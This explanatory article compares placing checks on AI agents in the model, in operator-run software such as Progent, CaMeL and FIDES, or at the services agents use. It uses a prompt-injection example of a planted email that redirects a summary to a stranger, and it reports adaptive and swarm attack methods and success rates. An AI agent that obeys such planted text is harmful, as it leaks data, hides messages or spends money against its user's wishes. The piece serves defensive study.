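# Placing checks on AI agents at the resources they use or inside the agents

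## Where a check on an AI agent can be placed

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps to do things such as search a mailbox, query a database, book a journey or pay a bill. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and gives it its credentials. Agents act mostly on resources, which are things that can accept or refuse a request, such as a mailbox, a web service or a bank account. Service providers run those resources, and they often don't know the operator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions rather than only fetch information.

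An agent can do damage through these tools because the model makes a mistake, because an outsider tricks it, or because the operator wants the damage done. A check is a rule that can stop an action before it takes effect. Engineers can put one in the model, in the software the operator runs around the model, or at the service that receives the request. The check's location determines what information it can use and who can switch it off.

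Suppose an assistant has access to its user's mailbox and payment card. The user asks it to send Alice a summary of last week's project emails and to buy one train ticket for at most $200. In one of those emails, a stranger asks for any summary to be sent to Bob as well. The user never mentioned Bob and does not want him to have the summary.

### The path of one tool call

The assistant's software first sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. The model can only answer with text or with a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software extracts the arguments, performs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may then request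 another tool. The loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. For this errand, it might run four times, to read the mailbox, send the summary, search for trains and buy a ticket.

Many agents use a shared standard for the next step, from the operator's software to the tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a *host*, the application the user runs; *clients*, which the host creates; and *servers*, which offer the tools. Each client connects to exactly one server. When the model picks a tool, the client sends that server a call with the tool's name and arguments. An example on the Model Context Protocol blog from July 2026 shows such a call as a single self-contained web request, with the tool's name in a header. Equipment on the network between client and server can therefore see which tool the agent is calling without reading the request's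 body.

The server passes the request to the mail system or the railway's booking system, or is part of that system. The service provider's software checks the credential sent with the request and decides whether to accept it before acting on the request. To sell the ticket, the railway must also charge the card, and the bank can refuse the charge.

Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own machines, and the operator's software usually receives the finished result. The operator can enable these tools or leave them off, but cannot inspect individual calls before they run.

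In the errand, the attack begins on the first turn of the loop, when the stranger's email comes back as a result. This is prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as text in the same input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the technology, which does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. It suggests viewing an attack as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Surapani and colleagues describe the attack as a violation of permission, because the user allowed the assistant to read the email but not to take orders from it. They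 add that the severity of an attack depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, not on how clever the planted text is.

Suppose the model falls for it and requests a message to Alice and Bob. Surapani and colleagues count at least six places where software could still inspect the call and block it:

1. a guard next to the model, which checks the tool's name and arguments;
2. a guard in the software that runs the loop, which also has the record of earlier steps;
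3. a wrapper around the individual tool;
4. a tool server or gateway that requests pass through;
5. the operating system or a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach;
6. the service itself.

Ahead of all six comes the model, since training or instructions may lead it to disregard the email and never propose the message.

These places differ in the information available to a check. A wrapper around the mail tool can compare the recipients with a list containing only Alice, if someone has supplied the list. A sandbox can stop the agent from deleting files, but it can't determine whether a message to Bob is part of the task. The mail service receives only a valid credential and an ordinary message with two addresses. Surapani and colleagues describe a recurring trade-off in which moving a check from the model toward the resource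 gives it more control over the outcome but less information about the task.

### The vocabulary of access control

Computer security had terms for most of this long before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard needs to know who is asking and what that person may do. *Authentication* verifies the requester's identity. *Authorization* grants a party access to something or, for agents, permission to perform an action. When the assistant connects to the mail service, authentication can establish that it acts for this user, but not whether it may send this message to Bob.

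Authorization for one step does not carry over to the next either. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a similar assistant, which prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a designated recipient. They argue for a separate authorization decision at each boundary between parties who only partly trust each other, such as when the assistant reads a record or sends its contents outside the organization. The assistant summarizing project emails needed access to them, but that access does not entitle it to pass their contents to anyone who asks.

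Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles recur throughout the debate about agents. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. For the errand, that is permission to read last week's project emails, send one message to Alice and spend up to $200 on one ticket. A general permission to send mail would also let the agent email Bob. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a modern example. A server may give an agent an identifier for a shopping basket to use in later calls, but the identifier only names the basket, so a server that authenticates its callers should check their authorization on every call.

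Checking every call may not stop the assistant from buying two tickets instead of one. A rule that refuses any purchase above $200 allows two tickets at $180 each. This can happen even if the assistant hasn't been hijacked. Zhou and Zhang note that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, so the assistant might buy a second ticket if the railway's confirmation is lost. To enforce "one ticket", something on the path has to count the purchases. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main gaps in present systems.

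The strictest standard for a check is older still. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Earlier defences had aimed at keeping outsiders out. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs of their own. Its answer was the *reference monitor*, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

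1. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can get past it.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without it, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standards.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the test to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, which broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

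A hijacked agent resembles the malicious user in Anderson's 1972 report because it is already inside the system and holds valid credentials. A language model cannot serve as a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because it takes in the attacker's text directly and no one can test it on every input. A check need not meet Anderson's standard to be worth having, though, and much of the later argument depends on this point. Anderson also spelled out limits of the concept. It assumes that the system has correctly identified every user and that communications are secure, and the monitor enforces a list written by an outside authority. If nobody has specified that a summary is for Alice alone, even a flawless monitor at the mail service will let the agent send it to Bob.

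### Who runs the check, and who can skip it

Sorting checks by whether they are inside or outside the model groups very different arrangements together. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes that a company write its security policies in one central system, isolated from its agents. In this design, small programs called sidecars run beside each agent, intercept its requests and block those that break policy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) likewise puts a control point between the agent's tool software and the service behind it. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent cannot choose its own policy, fake its identity or go around the control point, so the control point is a real barrier to a hijacked agent.

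A gateway run by a customer gives the railway no assurance, because the railway cannot count on every customer running one, and a customer who finds it a nuisance can remove it and send the same booking request directly. If the same software were installed in front of the railway's own booking system, every customer's agent would have to pass its check. The word "gateway" therefore doesn't show where a check is placed, which depends on who runs the software. The word "server" doesn't either, since a server under the Model Context Protocol can be a program on the user's own machine or a remote service that someone else operates.

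It is more useful to sort the placements by who administers the check and whether a hijacked agent, or an operator who doesn't want the check, can skip it.

| Where the check sits | Who administers it | Can a hijacked agent skip it? | Can an unwilling operator skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or instructions in the model | Model developer; operator for instructions | Yes, since the hijacking has already got past it | Yes, by changing the instructions or the model |
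| Agent software or tool wrapper | Operator | Only if it has another route to the service, such as a command line and the password | Yes |
| Sandbox or operating system | Operator | Only by breaking out | Yes |
| Gateway on the operator's network | Operator | Only if it has another route to the service | Yes |
| Gateway in front of the service | Service provider | Only if the service has another entrance | Only if the service has another entrance |
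| The service itself | Service provider | No | No, short of using a different service |

The first row is a *model guardrail*, a term that also covers classifiers meant to make the model refuse harmful actions. The next three rows are *operator-run checks*. Both kinds are *agent-side*. The last two rows are *resource-side checks*, a term that also covers rules that a network, such as a card network, applies on behalf of its member providers.

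The rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) fall roughly along this line. Servers *must* validate inputs, control access and limit how often agents call a tool, while clients only *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending them. Under the protocol's design principles, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, so the stricter requirements fall on the party with less information about what the user asked for. Withholding the conversation is good for privacy, but the $200 limit then reaches the railway only if someone sends it.

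Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, draw a related distinction. *System-level interventions* act on the AI system itself to shape its behaviour, for example through further training or prompting. *Agent infrastructure* consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that mediate their dealings with the world. They compare the two to improving road safety by training drivers and by equipping roads with traffic lights, roundabouts and camera-enforced speed limits, and describe them as "often complementary". Part of their case for infrastructure concerns the people an agent deals with. A summary of the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, gives the example of a user who instructs an agent to do something illegal. Alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as intended, do not assure the other party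 that a human will be held accountable.

This line differs from the one between operator and service provider. Chan and colleagues count as infrastructure both the "oversight layers" through which a user can intervene in an agent's actions and the separate channels that a service might open for agent traffic. They also allow for infrastructure within a single organization. A comparable check on the road is a speed limiter that a haulage firm fits to its own lorries. The limiter is not part of the driver's training, and the driver may be unable to defeat it, but the firm can remove it. The distinction between operator and service provider affects adoption. Chan and colleagues observe that oversight layers are useful even if few people adopt them, whereas a scheme for identifying agents works only if other parties recognize the identifiers.

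### Three positions and what divides them

Almost no one proposes only one check, and Surapani and colleagues recommend layers. The disagreement is over which layer to rely on when the others fail. Some would rely on the model, arguing that only something able to interpret the request and the email together can work out that Bob does not belong. Others would rely on software that the operator runs, which can hold a definite record of the task and refuse any action that departs from it, regardless of how the model interprets the task. A third group would rely on the resource, because every request has to reach it, no matter who built the agent or what they left out.

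Proposals for placing checks differ first in the threats they address. A planted email, a model that pursues its own aims and an operator intent on fraud are different threats, and a placement that stops one may do nothing against another.

The two sides also draw different lessons from existing services. Providers have for years issued credentials that limit what an outside program may do with a user's account. Supporters of resource-side checks can cite these as a mechanism that already exists. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* gives the opposing view that such systems determine what a credential allows, but not what a particular agent should do for a particular task.

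Operators and providers also have different incentives. An operator can install a gateway right away and benefits from it directly. A check at the railway or the mail service exists only if the provider builds it, and the provider would bear the cost of a finer-grained permission, while the benefit may go mostly to the user or to Alice.

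## The case for guardrails in the model

A company can train its model to disregard planted instructions without help from the services its agents use, such as a railway or a mail service. Every agent that runs on the new version gets the protection, even when it uses a service with no controls of its own. Attackers also benefit from scale. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic warns that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and take over every agent that obeys it. A fix in the model reaches all of those agents at once, whoever hosts the mailboxes.

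The better argument for guardrails in the model is that the model can compare an action with what the user asked for. This matters because many harmful actions use permissions the agent needs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The mail service receives only a request to mark one message as read, from an agent permitted to do so, and no rule about recipients or spending would catch it. The model, though, has the user's request, the marketing email and the proposed action in the same input, so it can infer that someone who asks for urgent messages does not want this one hidden.

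Whether Bob should receive the summary can also depend on what the emails mean. If the user had asked for it to go to everyone still working on the project, nobody could have listed the right recipients in advance. Deciding whether Bob is one of them would require reading the emails.

This advantage is limited to what is in the model's input. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier research in which an agent lists the files in a directory, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine administration, but together they make a ransomware attack. If the steps come in separate sessions, the model may have only some of them in its input, while the file server receives them all.

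### How developers build the guardrails

Google DeepMind uses simulated attacks to train its Gemini models to ignore injected instructions, according to its security team, quoted in SecurityBrief UK. An automated attacker writes instructions meant to extract sensitive information and plants them in realistic tasks. The company then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on examples where the right response ignores the planted instructions and completes the user's original request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested Gemini with attacks that adapt to the model's responses and used the results to improve Gemini 2.5.

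How well a model learns to resist attacks depends on the variety of attacks in its training data. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks to the training data, but the attacks clustered on two templates. Attacks from an unfamiliar family then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. Similarly, Anthropic's training on injections in tool results left early versions of one model more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

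An *instruction hierarchy* gives the model a rule for settling conflicts between instructions from different sources. The agent's software first labels each part of the input with its source: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, or data such as emails and tool results. Training then presents the model with such conflicts and rewards it for following the operator and the user while treating the data as material to work on. The model learns to respect the labels only imperfectly. Damianakis and Psounis cite research on the inner workings of models, which found that models register planted text in the user's style as user text even when it sits between markers that label it a tool result. The attack works better the more a model confuses tool results with user text.

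Classifiers work alongside the model and flag suspicious text or actions. Anthropic runs one kind, called probes, on tool results before the model acts on them, and another on the tool calls the model proposes. Its products combine the two in a setting called *auto mode*, so an attack has to get past both. In a browser test published in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, text planted by professional attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against the model alone and in none of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on.

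Safeguards around a model don't always help much. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5 on its own failed to resist 8.0% of the attacks it encountered. Anthropic's first set of safeguards lowered that rate only to 7.6%, and an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

### What attackers have achieved

Developers used to test defences mostly with a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how little such tests prove by letting the attacker revise the planted text in response to the defence. They tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. The original developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks worked. According to Damianakis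 and Psounis, the adaptive attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of them.

In a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants had advantages that real attackers rarely have, such as seeing the conversation so far and knowing the exact action to bring about, but each attack had to work in a single turn and could not build on the agent's response. More capable models were not reliably safer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the capable models and was the easiest to attack.

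Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. According to the Opus 5 card from July 2026, attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against that model in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Their chance within 15 attempts was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

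By September the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On the larger set the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8% within 15 attempts, and Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%. (Fable 5.1 already has a successor, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed in November.)

Replaying old attacks is a mild test, and Anthropic's September card includes a much harsher one. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In July, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and tested it on the same 40 scenarios it was trained on. The new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts. Probes cut that to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic treats this as a stress test because the attacker gets far more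 help than Anthropic expects real attackers to have.

In the same test, the new Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Every success came from a request that another safeguard, a classifier for dangerous cybersecurity content, had rerouted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier had thus given attacks a way around Fable 5.1's own guardrails. The zero may somewhat overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking.

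In November 2026 Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reported on an attacker made up of a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can try 20 planted texts on the target, look up the best texts the others have found and post notes for its team. In each of 100 scenarios, the swarm tries to make the target agent carry out one tool call that has nothing to do with the user's task, such as logging a set of vital signs when the user is booking a tutoring session. The attack succeeds only if the call has the right name and almost exactly the right inputs. The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded within 150 tries, for four attacking models, and within the full 320 tries, for the strongest of them.

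| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
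| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked immune if tested with only the three weaker attackers. The bottom three rows are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and even the weakest attacker succeeded against them in more than nine out of ten scenarios. The protection therefore covers only people whose operator picked a well-trained model, and someone who intends misuse can pick a model without it.

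The attacker's goals were harmless, so the test doesn't measure a model's ability to recognize danger, which would stop some real attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with openly malicious goals and Google's surrounding defences switched on. In that comparison, a version of the method with GLM-5.3 as the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

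### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts were independent, all *n* of them would fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that model, which was released in 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63.0%.

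So the attempts were not independent with equal chances of success, probably because some cases are much easier to break than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest, the average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%. The chance of success would be 34% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would also fit, and the hard cases may be very hard rather than impossible. But with any mixture, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, because the attacker soon breaks the easy cases and is left with the hard ones.

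Anthropic's July results for Opus 5 show this clustering. In a test where the model works a computer through its screen, Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the successes would have fallen in about nine scenarios, but they all fell in one.

For most operators, this clustering means less risk than the formula implies, because repeated attempts won't succeed in every case. It doesn't help an operator whose task is the weak one. It also doesn't help against an attacker who writes to many people, because the average number of successes is still the number of attempts times *p*. At 0.1%, the single-attempt rate for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, a million emails would yield about a thousand successes.

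The formula's estimate can also be too low. The strongest swarm broke 13% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. At a constant rate, it would have broken about 26% of them by the 320th try, but it broke 34%. With only 100 scenarios, some of that difference may be chance, but an attacker that learns from its failures should do better as it goes on.

### Falling rates and attackers who search

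None of these rates is a guarantee, and few people expect one. The security writer Bruce Schneier considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but he thinks blocking it in specific cases is getting much better (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier on Security, 2026). OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

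Supporters of guardrails can reply that no deployed safeguard, including sandboxes and gateways, offers a guarantee. Google presents its layers of defence as a way to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. By that measure, guardrails in the model have improved. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of attempted browser attacks that succeeded against the model alone fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, without any changes to websites.

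The reply is right about guarantees, but an attack success rate can't be read like a machine's failure rate. A brake that fails once in a million uses does so whether or not anyone wants to harm the driver. The rates in these tests are averages over the attacks the testers chose, and the next attacker will choose others. Damianakis and Psounis define a model's robustness as its resistance to whichever class of technique works best against it, so a test that omits that class overstates the model's safety. Even an adaptive attacker can miss the model's greatest weakness. They cite a test in which a general search broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while a search limited to faking the structure of a conversation's turns broke it in 64%.

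How much this matters depends on how easily an attacker can search. Anthropic argues that real attackers don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with every try. They also get less feedback. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant may learn nothing from a failed attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, when attacking Gemini 4 Argon, broke 8% of scenarios within 150 tries if it could read Argon's reasoning and none if it couldn't.

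But an outside attacker can practice on another model first. For its September browser test, Anthropic replayed attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, on Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none of the 110 scenarios with auto mode on.

Better models are also better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon was more skilled than the other models at making the planted tool call look like a step that the user's own task required. This is a central problem for guardrails in the model, because a model that judges actions by their meaning can misjudge that meaning, and a capable attacker can supply a plausible reason. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. Operator-run designs such as Progent and CaMeL limit what the agent can do even when the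 planted text has misled the model.

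## The case for checks run by the agent's operator

Even if planted text in an email sometimes misleads the model, the agent's operator can have ordinary software compare each proposed tool call with a record of the task, which names Alice as the only recipient. The software returns the same result for the same call, however persuasive the email was, and the operator doesn't have to wait for every mail provider and railway to build a check.

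Supporters also appeal to history. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers solved that problem by adopting parameterized queries rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. These queries fix the structure of a command before adding the user's text, so the database cannot mistake the text for a command. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same separation inside a model, so Narisetty and colleagues argue that it has to come from outside.

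### Rules over tool names and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of that name which checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on the call's arguments. For the errand, the list might be:

- allow reading emails, if they are last week's project emails;
- allow searching for trains;
- allow sending an email, if Alice is the only recipient;
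- allow buying a ticket, if the price is at most $200.

A message to Alice and Bob matches none of these, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent gets an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so it can remove Bob and continue. But the rules apply to one call at a time, so they would allow a second ticket.

Nobody will write such a list of permissions by hand for every task, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and the available tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says, no one can list the necessary permissions at the start. The drafting model has to read the email to work them out, and an instruction planted there could mislead it as well as the agent.

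Progent therefore passes each new draft to an SMT solver, a program that settles questions about logical formulas. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. The solver tests whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect at once. If it would allow any call that the old policy blocked, someone has to approve it. Between approvals, the agent can't gain permissions, even if an email has completely fooled the model that drafts the policies. In tests by Shi and colleagues, 6% of updates needed approval.

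### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL and FIDES check where a value came from. They accept a recipient's address if the user typed it, but not if it came from a stranger's email, however ordinary it looks.

CaMeL splits the work between two models, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoDojo*. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. The other reads the emails and extracts or summarizes what the program needs, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that record against a policy before every tool call. In the errand, the stranger's text reaches only the second model. It might spoil the summary, but it cannot add Bob to the line of the program already written to send the result to Alice.

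*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which a model picks one step at a time. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Alice and Carol may read one email, and Alice and Dan may read another, only Alice may read a summary of the two.

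When the mailbox tool returns the project emails, FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner passes the variable to an isolated model, which writes the summary into a second variable, and the planner puts that second variable into a message to Alice. The policy for sending messages can require that the recipient and the decision to send come from trusted data, while the body may contain anything. If the planner reads the emails itself, its later decisions count as untrusted and FIDES blocks the message.

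That would rule out many useful tasks, so Costa and colleagues let the planner ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an attacker's instructions.

Strictly enforcing the confidentiality label can block actions the user requested. For example, if one of the project emails never went to Alice, the agent could not send her a summary based on it. An operator can instead enforce only the integrity rule, assuming that a trusted request to share something is deliberate.

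CaMeL's developers call its records "capabilities", which can be confusing because the word has an older meaning, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes a CaMeL capability as a pair of sets, one for the sources that have influenced a value and one for the components that may read it. Holding such a label doesn't give anyone access to a mailbox. The label exists inside the operator's interpreter, where, in the words of *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL "tracks taint on data at runtime". The mail service can't verify the label because it receives the same credential and the same message whether the label was right, wrong or missing.

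### A gateway that every call must pass

An operator can build these checks into the agent's own software or run them in a gateway, and Progent supports both. In its proxy mode, the user routes traffic through Progent by changing the addresses of the model and the tool server, without changing the agent's code. A company can put many agents behind one gateway and add standing rules that the rules for a single task cannot override. A gateway can also count purchases and so block the second ticket. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that checks calls against assigned budgets and another that keeps a history of the whole session.

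All of this depends on the agent having no other route to the service. Calls to tools built into the agent, such as a command line, do not pass through Progent's proxy, and protecting those tools requires changes to the agent's code. A check on tool calls can also miss activity at lower levels, such as a browser's web requests or what a tool server's process does. Zhou and Zhang list systems that intercept those requests or confine those processes.

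Another remedy is to keep the credentials away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a custodian holds the user's secrets and carries out only the operation that the user approved. If a hijacked agent reaches a command line, it then has no password to use there.

### Results on fixed attacks

Most published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. It pairs ordinary user tasks with goals that an attacker plants in the data. The attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to draft the rules, and cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the number of user tasks completed.

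In this test, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee that permissions can only shrink without approval therefore gave no protection, and the 1.0% attack success rate depended largely on how good GPT-4o's rules were. The first draft of the rules, with no later updates, brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

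Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, no attack of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded, but the agent used nearly three times as much text. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic GPT-4o agent and none on FIDES with its policies switched on. However, the share of tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 59.0% in office work and from 93.3% to 47.6% on Slack. Many of these failures were intended. For example, if the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, the planner has to read the file, and FIDES then blocks the payment.

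AgentDojo barely tests this weakness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. In their own benchmark, all 60 tasks require this and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks without any defence, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. Progent's drafting model had difficulty setting the right permissions across a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until they blocked almost every useful action. CaMeL fixed its program before the details of the task were available.

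Some of the same researchers had earlier built a competing defence, which completed 30.0%. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes that defence, reports that CaMeL also completed none of AgentDojo's six open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own tests on the new benchmark because it needs extensive policies written for each environment, so CaMeL's score of zero may be partly due to a lack of suitable policies. Progent's drop is harder to dismiss, since Ma and colleagues also saw completion fall below 7% with two other models.

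### Attackers who adapt

Tests with fixed attacks once made guardrails in the model look far better than they were, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same could happen with checks run by the operator. They tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both acted as the agent and drafted the rules. They used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran every test three times. On average, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without a defence and in 4.2% with Progent. They then targeted the drafting model with an attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorized. This attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases.

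The test can show that Progent does not fail at the first attempt to fool its drafting model, but it is too small to show that adaptive attacks are weaker than ordinary ones or that Progent would withstand a determined attacker. Over all three runs, the percentages correspond to 17 successes for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one. The count fell from 13 to 5 on Slack and rose from 4 to 8 in banking. In the office environment, no attack worked even on the undefended agent. The three runs repeated the same tasks, so their close agreement is little evidence that the results would hold for other tasks. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the politer wording also made the agent less inclined to obey. If so, the low figure is partly due to a weak attack. They work for LaunchSafe, a company whose security tools rely on this kind of check.

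Ma and colleagues ran a larger test on 389 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. A strong model rewrote each planted text six times, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked. The table shows the share of pairs in which the rewritten attack succeeded, and the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Agent model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, Progent | Tasks, CaMeL |
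|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

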